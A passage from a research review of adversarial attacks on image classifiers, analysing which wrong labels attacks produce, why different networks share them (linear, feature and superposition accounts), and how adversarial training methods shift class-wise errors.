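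Fitting this model to the two digit matrices gives these results for some of the pairs:

| True digit → wrong label | PGD: predicted | PGD: observed | FGSM: predicted | FGSM: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 5 | 24.3% | 77.0% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| 6 → 5 | 21.6% | 65.8% | 25.1% | 16.3% |
| 9 → 5 | 23.7% | 4.5% | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| 9 → 4 | 11.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 4 → 8 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 31.2% | 60.0% |

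For 3s labelled as 5s, the pair effect is 3.2 under PGD and 1.3 under FGSM. Most of the FGSM figure is what one would expect given how common the label 5 is in general.

Entropy gives a summary for the whole matrix. Unevenness can be measured as the gap between the average entropy of the rows and the 3.17 bits of an even spread. With the weights fitted in this way, the gap divides exactly into a part due to general pull and a part due to pairs:

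| Matrix | Total unevenness | General pull | Pair effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40, ε = 0.3 | 1.09 bits | 0.20 bits (18%) | 0.89 bits (82%) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 0.94 bits | 0.61 bits (65%) | 0.33 bits (35%) |

The two matrices are about equally uneven. The unevenness comes mostly from specific pairs of digits in the PGD matrix, and mostly from a few wrong labels that are common for almost every digit in the FGSM matrix. The matrices come from different networks and budgets, so this difference can't be attributed to the attacks alone.

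A label can have a large weight even if it attracts only a few classes. Under PGD, 5 has the largest weight, 0.20, mainly because of the 3s and 6s, but it takes less than 5% of the errors from five of the nine other digits. Under FGSM, 8 behaves much more like a dominant label, taking at least 8.7% of the errors from every other digit. The weights also don't show whether a label's boundary is close to many classes or the attack adds that label's features to every image.

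ImageNet has too few validation photographs to fill the matrix, but the same split would be practical there because the general pull needs only one weight per label. Researchers could estimate pair effects for groups of classes, such as one dog breed labelled as another, instead of for every pair.

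## Agreement between networks and the features they share

Some wrong labels may appear more often than others because of chance in one training run or because of the data. If networks trained separately on the same data agree on a wrong class, the data is the likelier cause. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They attacked a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and gave the altered images to two simpler classifiers. One was a linear softmax classifier with no hidden layers. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores a class by how close the image lies to a learned centre.

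| Classifiers compared | Same wrong label, when both erred | Same wrong label, out of all images that fooled the maxout network |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout and softmax | 84.6% | 54.6% |
| Maxout and RBF | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Softmax and RBF | 53.6% | not given |

Dividing the second column by the first gives the rate at which the images fooled the other classifier at all, about 65% for softmax and 29% for RBF.

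The usual baseline of 11.1% is too low for the first column. Two networks with the same uneven misclassification matrix would often agree even if they chose labels independently for each image. They would agree about 30% of the time with the FGSM matrix of Wei and colleagues, and about 32% with the PGD matrix of Zheng and colleagues. The agreement that Goodfellow and colleagues found is well above both, which suggests that it depends on the individual image and not only on how often each label is produced overall. But they don't give a matrix for their own networks, and the maxout network did produce some labels much more often than others. When it received random noise, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5s and none were 8s.

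The comparison is also limited because every classifier saw the same altered images, which came from the maxout network's gradient. The agreement shows that several classifiers treat something in the perturbation as, say, a 5, but not that an attack on the softmax classifier's own gradient would also have ended at 5. The two matrices for digits come from direct attacks on each network, and they agreed on the most common wrong label for only one of the ten digits.

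### One linear classifier behind many networks

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a linear hypothesis to explain the agreement, in which networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights barely depend on which part of the data it learned from, because learning methods generalize. The weights determine the direction of an attack, so an attack on one network also works on the others and pushes them towards the same class.

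The hypothesis doesn't require two networks to have the same gradient. If both classifiers are linear, with weights w and w′, a perturbation ε · sign(w) computed for the first changes the second's score by ε · Σ w′ᵢ sign(wᵢ). Each term may be small, but the sum is large if w and w′ agree in sign on enough coordinates.

Two other results in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" fit this explanation. A linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong when every pixel was moved by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign. The paper also tested the averaged output of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. Averaging should have cancelled out any weaknesses the networks didn't share, but attacks on the whole group produced a 91.1% error rate, and attacks designed for just one member still produced 87.9%.

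The RBF network's behavior is harder to explain because its formula isn't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues took its 53.6% agreement with softmax as a sign that it still behaves partly like a linear classifier. They acknowledged that this hypothesis doesn't explain all the mistakes that carry over between models.

### Different gradients, same labels

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 ImageNet photographs. They found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another, and presented this as evidence against the linear hypothesis for large networks.

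Liu and colleagues altered photographs to fool VGG-16, without targeting a particular label, and found that other networks often made the same mistake. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label between 12.8% and 40.0% of the time, depending on the pair. If their errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, they would agree about 0.1% of the time. Agreement was highest between two of the ResNets and lowest between GoogLeNet and the deepest ResNet. The perturbations were large, averaging about 23 brightness levels out of 255, but random noise of about that size left every network more than 66% accurate.

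Labels that the attacker chose hardly transferred at all. On ImageNet, as *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* also notes, they transfer much less often than errors in general. The figures that Liu and colleagues give for VGG-16 allow a direct comparison:

| Photographs, out of 100, that got VGG-16's wrong label from | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
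| Untargeted attack | 15 | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Targeted attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Networks agree more often on the wrong labels that untargeted attacks produce than on target labels chosen by the attacker. Part of this gap arises because Liu and colleagues chose target classes far in meaning from the true class.

However, some changes to an image do lead different networks to the same distant label. When the attack had to produce the chosen label on four networks at once, the fifth network, which was not used in the attack, gave that label for 11% to 46% of the photographs. Liu and colleagues also tested these images on Clarifai.com, a commercial service with its own labels and unknown training data. It gave a label they judged close to the target for 18% of the images, compared with 2% for images made with VGG-16 alone.

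They argue that networks with unrelated gradients can agree because their boundaries still line up. All three ResNets gave "orange" as the first wrong label when a photograph of an anemone fish was moved along VGG-16's gradient. Farther out, even the ResNets gave different labels. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, including ones unrelated to attacks.

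Gradients that look unrelated may still share a small component. In images of this size, a cosine of 0.03 would look like zero in a table but would be about ten times what is expected by chance. The linear hypothesis needs only a small shared component, so near-orthogonal gradients weaken it without ruling it out.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that two accurate classifiers must share some adversarial perturbations, given certain assumptions about how the images are generated. The theorem doesn't require both classifiers to give the same wrong label, and theory so far doesn't cover which label they give.

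### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) focused mainly on the wrong label in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They started with images that two networks both classified correctly, attacked the first network, and sorted the successful attacks by whether the second network gave the true class, the first network's wrong class (a "same mistake") or another wrong class (a "different mistake"). They used three sets of small images with ten classes each: clothing, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has larger pictures.

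Most of the attacks that fooled the second network caused the same mistake as in the first. Attacks that transferred more often also caused the same mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99, but this correlation is high partly because same mistakes make up most of the successful transfers. The correlation with a separate measure is more informative. Waseda and colleagues measured how far each image had to move along the first network's gradient to leave its class in each network. The smaller the average gap between the two distances, the more often the networks made the same mistake, with correlations stronger than −0.90.

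In every comparison, some attacks caused different mistakes in the two networks, even when the networks were nearly identical. On STL-10, about 20% of targeted one-step attacks caused a different mistake in a second network that had the same design and initial weights and differed only in the order of its training images and similar random details. Some attacks also caused different mistakes in an earlier version of the attacked network. Larger perturbations caused more shared mistakes but didn't reduce the different ones. Random details of training therefore affect the wrong label, though less than the features the networks share.

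In the supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Waseda and colleagues repeated the test with photographs of 100 aircraft variants. Untargeted attacks still often caused both networks to give the same wrong label. For targeted attacks from a ResNet-18 to a VGG-16, the wrong labels matched in 6.0% to 9.8% of the errors, compared with 1% by chance. When an untargeted one-step attack caused the networks to give different wrong labels, the two labels were often aircraft from the same manufacturer, such as two Boeings, so counting only exact matches understates how much the networks agree.

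They also tried DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for the smallest perturbation that works. These perturbations almost never fooled a second network, and didn't transfer even to an earlier version of the attacked network, saved at epoch 80 of its 100 training epochs. The evidence for agreement therefore comes from attacks that go well past the first decision boundary. It is still unknown whether networks also agree on which boundary is nearest.

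### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks agree because they pick up the same fragile patterns from the data. Their definitions are for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

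E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it count as evidence against the true class. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person:

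1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose a wrong class, such as "dog".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "dog".
3. Store it with the label "dog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
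| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, one fixed wrong class for each true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class. If every cat is relabeled "dog", a network that learned what people see in the pictures would label real cats as dogs and score close to 0% on the test, so the 43.7% must come from those patterns. In the middle row, the perturbations might also add a little visible evidence for the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result for the fixed version in the last row, because the visible content there points to the wrong answer.

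This means that an attack towards "dog" adds features that networks also detect in real dogs, which would explain why a second network so often gives the same wrong label. But the experiment doesn't explain why an untargeted attack ends in "dog", because the researchers chose the target classes themselves and could reach all of them. The account could be extended by supposing that an untargeted attack ends in the class whose fragile patterns can be added to the image with the smallest change. This is the nearest-boundary explanation again, with a proposed reason why that boundary is nearest.

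Ilyas and colleagues also linked the features to transfer. They trained five network designs on the fixed-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Five designs is a small sample, but the trend is consistent with the link. They also describe perturbations, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from, so some adversarial examples are not made of non-robust features.

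### One image, two wrong answers

The feature account easily explains why two networks make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues extended it to cases where the networks make different mistakes, by supposing that one perturbation can contain patterns of two classes and that the networks weight these patterns differently. To test this, they altered images so that one network gave one chosen label and a second network gave another. On CIFAR-10, this worked for at least 92% of the images with each of the three pairs of networks they tried. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using either the first network's label or the second's.

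In most cases, the new networks learned usable patterns from both versions. For images made with two ResNet-18s, accuracy on unaltered photographs was between 50.1% and 59.2% whichever label the new networks were trained on. A single altered image can evidently carry usable patterns of two wrong classes. In two of the twelve cases, however, a new ResNet-18 scored about 10% or 11%, which is chance. One of these cases involved two VGG-16s with the same initial weights. Training on the first labels gave 63.5% accuracy and training on the second gave 11.0%, although the experiment's design doesn't distinguish between them. A failed training run seems a more likely cause than a lack of usable patterns in the images.

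In their mathematical example, two classifiers use the same features but respond very differently to the same attack. There are 1,000 features, each only weakly correlated with the class. Classifier A gives them steadily increasing weights, and classifier B gives them the same weights in reverse order. Both can be over 99% accurate. If an attacker flips the first 500 features, A's accuracy stays above 90%, while B's falls below 10%.

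### Overlapping class directions

None of this explains how a network stores the patterns, or why a push towards one class should disturb another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for an explanation in the network's internal space. A layer with m values can hold only m directions at right angles to one another. If a network has to represent more features than that, their directions overlap, which is called superposition. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, computes 1,000 logits from 512 values.

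Overlap causes interference. Suppose feature i has direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ. The layer's values are then h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and measuring feature j along its own direction gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

Other features contribute the second term. It stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features in the right combination.

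To study this in isolation, Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they knew the true class of every possible input. Each input is a set of numbers that count as evidence for the classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input x into a few values, h = Wx, and computes the logit for each class c as z_c = w_c·h. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's label without changing the true class.

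A perturbation δ changes h by Wδ. The logit of a destination class t minus the logit of the source class s therefore changes by (w_t − w_s)·Wδ, which equals Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)·δ. The vector Wᵀ(w_t − w_s) is the weight difference dⱼ from the boundary-distance formulas and, as before, the most efficient perturbation of a fixed Euclidean length points along it:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

If input i has internal direction vᵢ, its share of the perturbation is proportional to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s). The attack changes the evidence for classes s and t, and only when directions overlap does it also change the evidence for every other class whose direction aligns with w_t − w_s.

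### Seven classes in two dimensions

Their illustration has seven classes, one input value for each, and only two internal values, so the class directions are seven arrows in a plane. An attack changes an example of class 2 so that the network labels it class 6. The sign and size of the change to each input value depend on how that class's arrow lines up with the shift inside the network, although the changes look arbitrary.

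In this invented example, the arrows for classes 1 to 7 have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle in that order. The network uses each class's arrow both to write and to measure that class. The input has evidence of 1 for class 1 and none for the other classes. The table shows the best attack towards class 2, at the point where classes 1 and 2 tie. For simplicity, inputs may go slightly below zero.

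| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with w₂ − w₁ | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0 | −0.68 | −0.85 |
| Evidence at the tie | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The evidence for class 1 is still overwhelming, yet the network's prediction is about to change. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 7, which are neither the original class nor the new one. The perturbation has a length of 0.23, but a tie would need a length of 0.71 if the directions didn't overlap. That tie would be justified, because the evidence for the two classes would be equal.

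The same layout also affects which wrong label appears. The logit of class 3 rises more than twice as fast as that of class 2. If the attacker keeps going in the same direction, the label changes from 2 to 3 at about 3.6 times the length needed for the tie. A class can therefore become the wrong label because its direction overlaps with a perturbation towards a different class.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with the perturbations PGD found in three other versions of the task. The cosine between the two, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was 0.00. Some of this match is expected because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of a margin. Attacks that don't use the network's gradient are a stricter test. With 90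 classes, the cosine with the formula was 0.79 for an attack that estimates the gradient from small trial changes, and 0.55 for one that makes random changes and keeps those that help.

Because the formula takes the wrong class as an input, the high cosines show that the perturbation is predictable once both classes are known, but not that the wrong class could have been predicted beforehand.

Other experiments changed the overlap. When the network had as many internal values as classes, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded at any budget. With two internal values, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs.

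### When two networks arrive at the same layout

If the layout of the directions determines the attack, two networks with matching layouts should be vulnerable to the same attacks, even if one layout is rotated relative to the other. If a matrix Q rotates every direction in the first network to give those in the second, the best perturbation in the second is (QW)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s). Because QᵀQ = I, this equals Wᵀ(w_t − w_s), the best perturbation in the first.

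Stevinson and colleagues varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data, then compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random starts.

| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of layouts (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 0.18 | 5% |
| Active in fixed pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
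| Arranged in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

This is the clearest answer so far, at least for a toy network, to whether the wrong label depends on the data or on chance. When the evidence is independent, no arrangement of the classes fits the data better than another, so the random start determines which classes end up as neighbours. When the evidence is strongly correlated, only one arrangement is good, and every network finds roughly that one. The study counts any attack that fooled the second network, whatever label it gave. However, two networks that differ only by a rotation compute identical logits, so they would also give the same wrong label.

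### Vision transformers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they used the gradients at the image to estimate how much the perturbation pushed each class's logit, and measured how much each class's direction overlapped with w_t − w_s. They left out the source and destination classes because those would match automatically. In one example, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

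On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the two measures fell from 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 values to 0.81 with 3, 0.59 with 5 and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 values to 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect in a network without a narrow layer. It made the network use fewer dimensions, and as the number in effective use fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

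The number of dimensions alone explains some of this trend. Any shift that takes an image from truck to car must point at least partly along the difference between the truck and car directions. Random shifts with that property would have an average cosine with this difference of about 0.64 in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. The observed cosine of 0.89 in two dimensions is well above the random average, so overlap does seem to shape the attack when there are few dimensions. In ten dimensions, the observed 0.16 is no higher than the random average.

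The layouts were also similar across random starts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the networks' tables of overlaps was 0.99 with 2 values and 0.80 with 10. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, had neighbouring directions. Stevinson and colleagues think that these layouts reflect which classes the network finds hard to tell apart. If so, the layouts would probably resemble the table of the network's ordinary mistakes.

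One of their checks supports this. They took a transformer pretrained on 14 million other images, added the narrow layer and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The resulting network made almost no mistakes, and the shared layout disappeared. The classes were about equally far apart, and their order changed with the random start. If layout decides the wrong label, networks with large-scale pretraining should agree less on that label than networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The paper has no counts of wrong labels for either kind of network.

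Another of their tables limits what superposition can explain:

| Values in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy under attack stays low at every width. But cutting the overlap to a fifth also gave almost no protection, and the network with the most overlap kept slightly more of its accuracy on unaltered images when attacked (20% against 15%). Overlap in the last layer therefore can't be the main reason these attacks succeed. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and suggests that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest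 perturbation. Earlier layers may contain superposition too, but nobody can read their features directly from the weights.

### Adversarial training and superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in the other direction by making networks robust and checking whether superposition fell. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 values and then reconstructs them. When the features are rarer, the network can pack in more of them and is easier to attack. After adversarial training, the networks stored fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis compared one pair of networks in detail, and the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

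The arrangement of the features mattered as well as the amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, each pair sharing one dimension. Robust networks often had less superposition than ordinary ones, but their features were arranged very similarly. If that also holds for image classifiers, adversarial training could make attacks succeed less often without much changing which wrong classes they produce. Gorton and Lewis don't test this, and their toy network has no classes.

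For ImageNet, they relied on indirect evidence from ResNet-18s. They trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features, and the errors were smaller for robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. However, adversarial training may also leave simpler patterns of activity, which would be easier to rebuild even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

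Gorton and Lewis also counted active features during attacks on the ResNet-18. In the last stage, unaltered photographs activated 126 features on average, photographs attacked with FGSM activated 128, and those attacked with PGD activated 351. The two attacks evidently disturb the last layers in different ways. This may be related to the difference between one-step and many-step attacks in the digit matrices, but that is a guess, because Gorton and Lewis didn't record which wrong labels the attacks produced.

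### Rival explanations and different levels

Several of these accounts fit together. Boundary geometry predicts the wrong label once the directions w_t − w_s are known, superposition explains why those directions involve unrelated classes, and correlations in the data influence how the network arranges the directions. Stevinson and colleagues also see the linear hypothesis as compatible with superposition. In their view, linearity lets gradient attacks work, and overlap determines which directions are sensitive.

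The main dispute is about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a non-robust feature's fragility to the data, so any network that uses the feature inherits the weakness. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network, where its direction doesn't overlap with those of other features, and fragile in another. Their toy task supports this, since attacks vanished when the network had enough room to keep the features' directions apart. However, they designed the task so that all the evidence is genuine, which leaves no fragile patterns to learn. Photographs do contain such patterns, as the training experiments with wrong labels show. Gorton and Lewis offer a compromise, proposing that those experiments work because the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features.

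The pretrained transformers would be good models for testing the two views. Researchers could fine-tune several of them on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, attack each with its own gradient, and compare the wrong labels image by image. If the layout of the last layer determines the wrong label, then when one network mislabels a cat as a dog, another should often mislabel the same cat as a truck or a frog. If fragile patterns in the photographs determine it, every network should mislabel most of the cats as dogs.

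## Retraining networks on the classes they confuse

Researchers can also investigate what determines a network's wrong labels by changing its training. The most common change is adversarial training. At each step, researchers attack the current training images, usually with PGD, and adjust the network's weights to make it more likely to label the altered images correctly. Many attacks on the finished network fail, but others still succeed, and the wrong labels they produce can differ from those of an ordinary network.

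### The matrix after adversarial training

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained networks in this way on six datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers. Under PGD, the errors on all six were concentrated among similar classes. For example, the house-number network often mistook 6s and 8s for each other, and the STL-10 network almost never mistook a dog for a truck. If attacks often turned one class into another, they usually did the reverse often too.

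The matrices for ordinary digit networks were less symmetric, with correlations between the two directions of 0.46 under PGD and 0.11 under FGSM. Tian and colleagues judged symmetry by the colours of the cells, so there is no equivalent figure for their networks.

The way the tables count errors may explain part of the difference. In the tables for ordinary networks, the wrong labels in each row add up to a fixed total, so a larger share for one means smaller shares for the others. The rows for adversarially trained networks also include failed attacks, which weakens this effect. For handwritten digits, there are hardly enough errors to judge symmetry, because the network kept more than 95% of its accuracy under attack, leaving at most about 500 errors across ninety cells.

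The most detailed breakdown covers 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images of cats. The network was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs before and after an attack. It misclassified 738 of the images, including 254 as dogs (34% of the errors), 139 as frogs and 113 as deer. It labeled only 97 as vehicles, whereas an even spread over the nine wrong labels would have given 328. The entropy of the wrong labels is 2.66 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about six labels.

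"Dog" is also a common wrong label for cats in ordinary networks. Hou and colleagues found that PGD made a network that appears to have had no adversarial training label more than 40% of cats as dogs. Adversarial training may therefore prevent many errors without changing the most common wrong label. That would fit Gorton and Lewis's finding that the features in their toy networks kept a similar arrangement after adversarial training.

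Tian and colleagues also changed which wrong labels attacks produced by changing the training data. They put coloured backgrounds behind handwritten digits, giving some classes, such as 2 and 3, the same background. After adversarial training, attacks made the network mistake digits for others with the same background. The digits' shapes hadn't changed, so the backgrounds must have caused the new pattern. However, the perturbation budget was 0.5, enough to turn a black pixel and a white one the same grey, so the attack may have hidden much of the digits' shape.

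### Some classes gain much less than others

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. In the networks of Tian and colleagues, the gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst classes was 6 percentage points for handwritten digits, 52.8 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, cars were the most robust class and cats the least across all four training methods and five attacks.

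Tian and colleagues compare the CIFAR-10 gap with a 10.8-point gap for ordinary training, but the 10.8-point figure is for unaltered images. Under a strong attack, an ordinary network misclassifies nearly every image of every class, so its gap would also be small. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) compares the two kinds of training more directly. On unaltered images, adversarial training increased the error rate for cats and dogs much more than for cars and ships. It also reduced the error rate under attack less for cats and dogs than for cars and ships.

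### Putting more weight on similar classes

Hou and colleagues turned their argument that untargeted attacks favour similar classes into a training method, self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), which puts more weight on those classes. It first rescales the last layer so that the logit for class j is s · cos θⱼ, where θⱼ is the angle between the image's features and the class's weights, and s is a fixed scale. The training loss then uses these adjusted logits:

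- True class y: (1 − cos θ_y + β) · s · cos θ_y
- Wrong class j: (cos θⱼ + β) · s · cos θⱼ

The constant β keeps the factors in brackets from reaching zero. Suppose an image of a cat has cosines of 0.8 for "cat", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". With the default s = 5 and β = 0.2, the original logits are 4, 3 and 0.5, so the network gives "cat" a probability of 72%. The adjusted logits are 1.6, 2.4 and 0.15, which give "dog" 64%. The image therefore counts as a mistake in the loss, and training keeps pushing the two classes apart. If the factors are held fixed when the gradient is computed, the push against "dog" is about twice as strong as before, and the push against "truck" is slightly weaker.

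SPAT also penalizes changes in each class's probability between the original image and its attacked version. Hou and colleagues compared it with several other forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.35% | 46.70% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 82.12% | 51.82% | 47.32% |
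| MART | 83.08% | 54.87% | 47.87% |
| SEAT | 83.20% | 55.86% | 47.43% |
| SPAT | 84.08% | 58.33% | 48.09% |

AutoAttack combines four attacks and is usually a stricter test than PGD. SPAT's lead over the next best method shrinks from 2.47 points under PGD-20 to 0.22 under AutoAttack. Hou and colleagues say that results typically varied by less than 0.5 points between runs, so the 0.22-point lead could be due to chance.

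Without any of SPAT's changes, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 51.82%. Rescaling the last layer raised it to 54.58%, adding the factors that give similar classes extra weight raised it to 56.14%, and adding the penalty on changed probabilities raised it to 59.56%. The extra weight on similar classes therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement.

Under attack, the ordinary network labeled over 40% of dogs as cats, while the SPAT network mislabeled only 30.6% this way. Since the ordinary network apparently had no adversarial training, any form of such training might have produced much of this drop. A comparison with the TRADES network would be more informative.

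The remaining errors may even have become more concentrated on cats. If the figures are shares of all attacked dogs, and half of those dogs kept their correct label on the SPAT network, then about 61% of the misclassified dogs were labeled as cats. On the ordinary network, where nearly every attack succeeds, that share would be a little over 40%.

### Whether errors disappear or move

Tian and colleagues tested what happens to attacked images when the class they are mistaken for is removed from the training data. They took 200 cat images that attacks had caused a network to label as dogs, and trained a new network without dogs. Under attack, the new network labeled 119 of the images correctly and gave the other 81 a different wrong label. Some of the 119 might have been labeled correctly even with dogs in the training data, because retraining alone can change which images a network gets wrong.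 Removing an unrelated class, such as ships, would have been a useful control for this.

In a less drastic change, Tian and colleagues reduced the weight of the TRADES penalty for dogs from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes a later method, DAFA, as giving each class its own loss weight and margin to trade robustness between similar classes.

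Tian and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds of the 1,000 test cats with plain white, first on the original TRADES network and then on the one with less weight on dogs:

| Label after the attack | Original background | White background | White background, less weight on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 262 | 403 | 435 |
| Dog | 254 | 136 | 84 |
| Another animal | 387 | 306 | 298 |
| Vehicle | 97 | 155 | 183 |

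With both changes, 170 fewer attacked cats were labelled as dogs and 173 more kept their correct label. But the number labelled as vehicles nearly doubled, mostly because the number labelled as airplanes rose from 34 to 93. The network may mistake a white background for sky, since the background also raised the number of unattacked cats labelled as airplanes from 18 to 39.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, removed birds, cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 and retrained. The average error rate under PGD fell by 17.2 points, from 52.9% to 35.7%. Much of this fall probably comes from no longer counting the hardest classes. In a comparable network from Tian and colleagues, leaving those four classes out of the average, without retraining, lowers the error rate from 47.8% to 36.3%. This 11.5-point fall is about two-thirds as large as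 the one Sun and colleagues found.

### Weak source classes and attractive destinations

A confusion matrix can be uneven because some source classes are easy to attack or because some wrong labels attract many errors. Sun and colleagues tried to correct both with Balance Adversarial Training (BAT). To help the easily attacked classes, BAT stops each attack at the decision boundary and trains on the last correctly classified version of the image and the first misclassified one. Those classes therefore don't get images far past the boundary. To even out the wrong labels, BAT adds a penalty that pulls the network's probabilities for both versions towards an even spread.

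On CIFAR-10, BAT reduced the worst-class error rate under PGD-20 from 81.2% to 70.3%, and the average error rate from 52.9% to 44.5%. Removing the penalty for uneven destinations raised the worst-class error rate to 73.9%, and training on ordinary images and full-strength attacks instead of boundary images raised it to 77.7%.

*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to a small "student" network that learns from a robust "teacher" using only synthetic images. It generates more images of classes with small margins under attack, so cats made up 31.4% of the images instead of 10%. It also changes the training attacks to spread probability more evenly over the wrong classes. A further step is meant to make the fragile features of the synthetic images favour all classes equally.

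| Version of FERD | Average accuracy under PGD | Worst class under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.1% | 38.6% |
| Without extra images of weak classes | 54.4% | 34.6% |
| Without evenly spread attacks | 54.2% | 37.4% |
| Without evenly spread attacks or features | 53.5% | 36.2% |

Helping the weak source classes raised accuracy on the worst class more than spreading the attacks evenly did. The 1.2-point gain from spreading the attacks is also within the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points for 1,000 images. Under AutoAttack, the full method's accuracy on its worst class dropped to 19.6%, only 1.1 points above the best earlier method.

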